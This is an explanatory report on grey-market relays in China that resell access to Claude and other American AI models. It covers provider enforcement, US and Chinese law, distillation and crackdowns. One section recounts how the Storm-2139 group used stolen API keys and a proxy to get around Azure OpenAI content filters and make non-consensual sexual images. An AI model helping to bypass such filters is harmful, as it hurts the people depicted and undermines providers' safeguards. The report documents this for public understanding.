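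Anthropic justifies its regional rules as a way to prevent military use and distillation of its models. Company spokesman Michael Aciman, quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, presented identity verification as one of several evolving enforcement methods. On that view, a check is worth having if it delays the most dangerous users or makes large-scale distillation more expensive, even if it doesn't stop everyone. Anthropic also wanted its ownership rule to draw attention to the risks and build support for export controls, which the rule can do even when companies evade it.

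Anthropic appears to have often enforced its rules late. According to TMTPost, its IPO prospectus stated that customers it later found in breach of its policies or commercial terms had supplied about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion in revenue. TMTPost infers that Chinese users contributed a large part of it, but the figure covers every kind of breach and the prospectus gives no breakdown by country. Enforcing its rules sooner could lose Anthropic a great deal of revenue.

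As of November 12, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed after them. Until it does, the price of verified accounts may be the best public measure of how well the checks work. If the extra charge for a verified account rises and stays high, Anthropic has made identities harder to buy. If it falls while the accounts last just as long, recruiters are finding people to pass the checks faster than Anthropic can find the accounts.

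## The legal position of VPN sellers and AI resellers

When Anthropic closes an account used by a relay, the relay can buy another. But a court can take away the relay's website, and police can detain the person who runs it. VPN sellers in China have faced those risks for years.

China licenses VPNs instead of banning them outright. In January 2017 its industry ministry announced that nobody could run a cross-border VPN without official approval, and that companies renting approved lines from state carriers could use them only for their own work. That July, Apple began removing unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese app store. It later told two US senators that it had removed 674 of them in 2017. Many VPN companies are based abroad, beyond the reach of Chinese police, but Apple has a large business in China and complied.

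Chinese courts have punished sellers much more severely than users. In 2017 a man in Guangdong received nine months in prison for selling VPN software, and another in Guangxi received five and a half years for running an unlicensed service. Users more often get a warning or a fine of up to 15,000 yuan (about $2,100). But in 2023 police in Hebei confiscated more than a million yuan that a programmer had earned by working for a foreign company through a VPN.

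The United States has paid for tools that China forbids. The Open Technology Fund began in 2012 as a programme of Radio Free Asia and is now a separate non-profit. Congress funds it through the agency that oversees America's foreign broadcasters, and it has supported Tor and several VPNs. The US Treasury has also allowed companies to supply VPN software to Iranians despite sanctions. But in March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end the Open Technology Fund's grant, and the fund sued to keep it. Free VPNs cost more to run as more people use them, so losing a grant can reduce supply even when no law has changed.

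### Which laws a relay may break

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own terms bar people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off China in 2024 without a US government order. Someone in Shanghai who asks Claude for help with a spreadsheet breaks Anthropic's rules but usually not a US export control. The exception was the 18 days in June 2026 when the government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Chainalysis writes that the US government bars people in China from using Claude and ChatGPT, and describes relays as a way around export controls, which is wrong for most models.

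How a relay gets its accounts therefore matters more under American law than the fact that it resells them.

| What the relay does | Main legal issue in the US | What may be hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Resells access from accounts it opened and paid for | Breach of contract | That its customers, who never accepted the provider's terms, owe the provider anything |
| Pays with stolen cards | Fraud | Who used the card |
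| Uses stolen API keys | Unauthorised computer access, and often fraud | Who stole the key, and whether the relay knew |
| Opens accounts under false names after a ban | Breach of contract, possibly fraud or unauthorised access | Whether breaking the provider's rules amounts to a crime |
| Gives a customer access to a model the government has restricted | Export control | Whether the restriction covers that model and that customer |

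A relay that uses several kinds of account can break several of these laws at once, even if every customer sees the same service.

Courts haven't settled when breaking a contract is also a computer crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer crime law. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A relay that opened an account honestly and then resold access could make a similar argument. Its case would be weaker if it continued after a ban. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A relay using a stolen key would have a weaker case still, because it never had permission.

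Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that the same computer crime law may fit distillation better than trade-secret law does, because the campaigns used fraudulent credentials. It's unclear whether answers collected from a commercial AI service can count as trade secrets. According to the article, criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce under either law.

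### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

A provider can do more in court when the accounts are stolen and some of the equipment is in the United States. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images through Azure OpenAI, its service that sells access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the keys came from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

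The group allegedly distributed a program for requesting images, along with a proxy that forwarded the requests using stolen keys. Microsoft says the defendants also bypassed its content filters and produced thousands of harmful images, some of them sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into those who wrote the tools, those who adapted and supplied them, and those who used them. The suppliers often charged for different levels of service, much as relays do.

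Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, the date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The complaint alleges unauthorised access, bypassing technical protections, trademark misuse and racketeering, along with two claims under Virginia law. One of these is interference with contracts, which a provider could try against a relay that never signed its terms.

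None of the four people Microsoft later named appears to live in the United States. Microsoft relied partly on the location of the group's infrastructure to bring the case in Virginia. The group had allegedly used an Amazon server in the state, as well as web addresses ending in .org and .net, which are managed by organisations based there.

The court let Microsoft seize a website before the company had identified all the defendants. A Microsoft spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* that the company could then redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. The court also gave Microsoft faster access to evidence, including from places that hosted part of the group's infrastructure.

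In February 2025 Microsoft named Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam as defendants. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for the time being.

Microsoft also sued some of the users. Three of them, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, didn't seem to have made anything that broke its content rules, but Microsoft considered knowingly using the stolen access enough grounds to sue. A relay's customers could face the same claim if they knew the relay used stolen keys, though many presumably don't know where its accounts come from.

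Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a final judgment against the four people it named, or any criminal conviction. In February 2025 it was still preparing to refer the case to police and prosecutors in the United States and abroad. By then it had taken one important website offline and set members of the group against each other. Some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and others published the lawyers' personal details.

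Microsoft sees this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. But a quarrel among members doesn't show how many people stopped, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that relays still often used stolen API keys.

A similar suit could reach some of the relays that sell Claude. Team Cymru found a cluster of 304 relays on servers in the United States, where a court can order a hosting company to preserve evidence or disconnect a machine. It would be harder to act against a relay that pays for its accounts and runs entirely on equipment and web addresses controlled from China.

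### Washington's response to distillation

The White House memo of April 23, 2026 accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation but created no new offence. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the administration promised to share information about attacks, help companies coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible to account. The September advisory, AA26-251A, gave companies recommendations and also made nothing illegal.

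Uren expects these steps to make some difference but not to stop distillation. He compares them to the measures that failed to prevent Chinese theft of intellectual property over the previous 20 years. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", so Chinese police seem unlikely to investigate a major laboratory at America's request.

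The US government already has stronger powers. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The government needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to add a company. If listing didn't work, the president could authorise sanctions on individual researchers and the people who run relays, and finally on the laboratories.

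Putting a company on the US Entity List is meant to restrict its access to technology such as chips, but does little to stop it from buying a model's answers through a relay. The US government listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling Claude for ten days in June 2026. Listed companies have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule that would cover any company at least half owned by listed ones could help, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

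Sanctions on relay operators would be more direct. American companies could no longer do business with them, and many foreign banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would probably avoid them too. But Chainalysis found that relays also take payment through WeChat and Alipay, which would be less affected. Just Security warns that China could respond to wider sanctions by restricting exports of critical minerals.

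Congress could make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service, as Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, recommended in May 2025. Prosecutors could then bring cases over what is now mainly a contract dispute, though it would still be hard to arrest anyone in China.

A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet. A company can rent an American chip in a foreign data centre without ever receiving it, so rules written for shipments may not cover the rental. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. It is aimed mainly at rented computing power, and its effect on relays would depend on whether the Commerce Department also treated using a hosted model as access to controlled technology.

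### What China requires of a relay

Reselling AI does not by itself make a relay illegal in China. Yang (2026), in *热点回应丨如何甄别靠谱的“AI中转站”* ("How to identify a reliable AI transfer station"), interviewed Ji Yan, a specialist at the state-owned carrier China Mobile. Ji considers large cloud companies' AI platforms legitimate and sees little legal risk in businesses that buy official API access in bulk and resell it. He objects to relays that share pools of accounts or exploit a foreign model's website without permission. China Mobile runs one of the platforms he recommends, so he isn't neutral about its competitors.

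Foreign models face an additional obstacle. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to file its model with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. An app built on someone else's filed model can use a simpler registration process. By the end of April 2026, the regulator had recorded 868 filed services and 530 registered apps.

A relay can't use the simpler route for Claude because that route requires a filed model, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Shao Shiwei, a Shanghai criminal lawyer, told China Newsweek that there was no fully compliant way to sell foreign models such as Claude and GPT. The filing rules don't cover a company that uses a model only internally, but other laws apply to what its staff send abroad.

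A commercial website also needs a licence. Tang Ke, the relay operator whose supplier began asking for one, learned that a licence to operate in a single province requires, among other things, a registered company with at least 1 million yuan in capital. That is 200 to 500 times the 2,000 to 5,000 yuan it costs to start an informal relay. The money stays in the business, but few people running a relay as a side job could raise it.

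Shao also pointed out that sending customers' code, contracts or conversations to a foreign server counts as exporting data. Above a certain scale, the relay's operator must pass a security assessment, sign a standard contract or obtain certification. Small operators have no general exemption from China's data laws.

Relay operators run the most serious risk when they get access by defeating a foreign provider's technical checks. Shao thinks a Chinese court could treat this as breaking into a computer system or supplying tools for it. The VPN seller in Guangdong was convicted of a similar offence. Shao estimated that the operator of a relay with 10,000 users and monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison. Chinese criminal law may therefore protect Anthropic's access controls, even though China's government does not want to enforce Anthropic's ban on Chinese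 customers.

The Ministry of State Security's warning of June 8 was milder than these penalties suggest. As reproduced in ChinaQW's *“AI中转站”风险不容小觑 国家安全部发布提示* (2026), it acknowledges that relays offer cheap, convenient access and fill a gap in the market. It mentions that they can bypass restrictions on network access and cross-border transfers, then warns that data may be leaked and resold. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) also lists unauthorised data transfers among the ministry's concerns. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its attention from AI developers to intermediaries.

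### The Shanghai and Hangzhou cases

The best-documented police case is that of a relay owner in Shanghai, known online as Guapi, who announced in May 2026 that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models. According to China Newsweek, he was out on bail, expected to be convicted and had given up his gains. He said he had made no profit and couldn't refund his customers.

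Chinese police can normally hold a suspect for at most 37 days unless prosecutors approve a formal arrest, so his release suggests that prosecutors hadn't approved one. He doesn't say whose models he obtained, or how. His account is therefore evidence that police will act against some ways of getting access, but not that he was prosecuted for selling American AI.

TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦* ("The life and death of AI transfer stations"), a contributed column published in August, describes a broader campaign in which police and internet regulators closed sites and detained operators. Its account warrants caution because it dates Guapi's detention to May. He announced his release that month after 37 days in detention, so police must have detained him by late April.

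The reports from August are even weaker. The Epoch Times' *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) ("Operator of overseas AI relay says police summoned him") relies on screenshots of a group chat. In one, a relay's administrator told customers that Hangzhou police had summoned and disciplined him, and that relays without the right licences had to close by a deadline. The article cites no police statement and quotes an analyst and an academic under pseudonyms. The newspaper also strongly opposes China's Communist Party.

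The same article describes a service in Chongqing that stopped offering foreign models at the end of July. In a notice, the operator attributed this to an expired contract with a supplier and didn't mention the police. The operator may have left them out deliberately, but the notice isn't evidence of a raid. Some social media users claimed that police were calling in operators once they had many customers, and that most of the relays still working were small. If true, this would support the prediction that large relays are easier to find, but nobody has tested it.

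### Whether the pressure has reduced supply

VPN users in China usually had the support of at least one government. A developer could work openly in Canada or the United States, apply for American funding and rent servers from companies that had no objection. Chinese police could arrest local resellers, but the software stayed available abroad. A relay selling Claude has no country where it is similarly safe. Moving its servers to the United States may help it escape the Chinese police, but Anthropic can sue it there. American courts can do little to an operator who stays in China, but the Chinese police can detain him.

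However, the two governments aren't working together, and neither is trying to stop every relay. Washington is mainly concerned with distillation, and Beijing with unlicensed businesses and the data they send abroad. A relay that serves a few dozen programmers may not matter much to either.

The TMTPost column makes the strongest claim that supply has fallen. People in the trade roughly estimated that 60 to 70 percent of the grey-market relays they could find online had disappeared within three months after officials signalled in May that regulation was tightening. The column notes that no official body has counted the relays.

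Many would have disappeared anyway. The column also cites a security team that returned to a group of relays after six months and found more than 70 percent of their web addresses dead. If relays close at a steady rate and 30 percent survive six months, the share surviving three months is

√0.30 ≈ 0.55

so about 45 percent would close in any three-month period. Against that baseline, a loss of 60 to 70 percent would suggest that the crackdown had some effect. But the column also reports that many small relays last only one to three months. If the average life is two months and relays close at a steady rate, about 78 percent would close within three months with no crackdown at all.

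Neither calculation includes new relays, or old ones that return under another address, which the column describes as common. The supply of relays can therefore stay constant even when they close at a high rate. The column also attributes some closures to AI providers banning the accounts that relays depended on.

Later reports show that the trade survived. In September Markovic reported Team Cymru's count of more than 10,000 relay servers, and in October IANS said the market for Claude in China had expanded rapidly. Neither provides a comparable count from before May, so supply could have fallen over the summer and recovered, or never fallen much. Prices showed no sign of a severe shortage. Ahn's column, written after Anthropic's September allegations, still described American models selling for a tenth of the official price.

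The crackdown on VPNs may have had a larger effect, but it took years. The estimated share of Chinese internet users who used circumvention tools fell from 30 percent to 3 percent between 2018 and 2022, when China was also improving its technical blocking. A few months of pressure on relays is too short a time to judge its effect.

Legal pressure may also change what relays sell before it reduces their number. Tang Ke was building a new platform with officially authorised models at higher prices, and another operator, Su Ning, was moving from language models to tools for making videos and images. The Chongqing service kept its website open after dropping foreign models. A VPN seller had no legal way to sell access to blocked websites, but a relay operator can switch to Chinese models and keep the same software and many of the same customers. Access to Claude could therefore shrink even if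 the number of AI resellers keeps growing.
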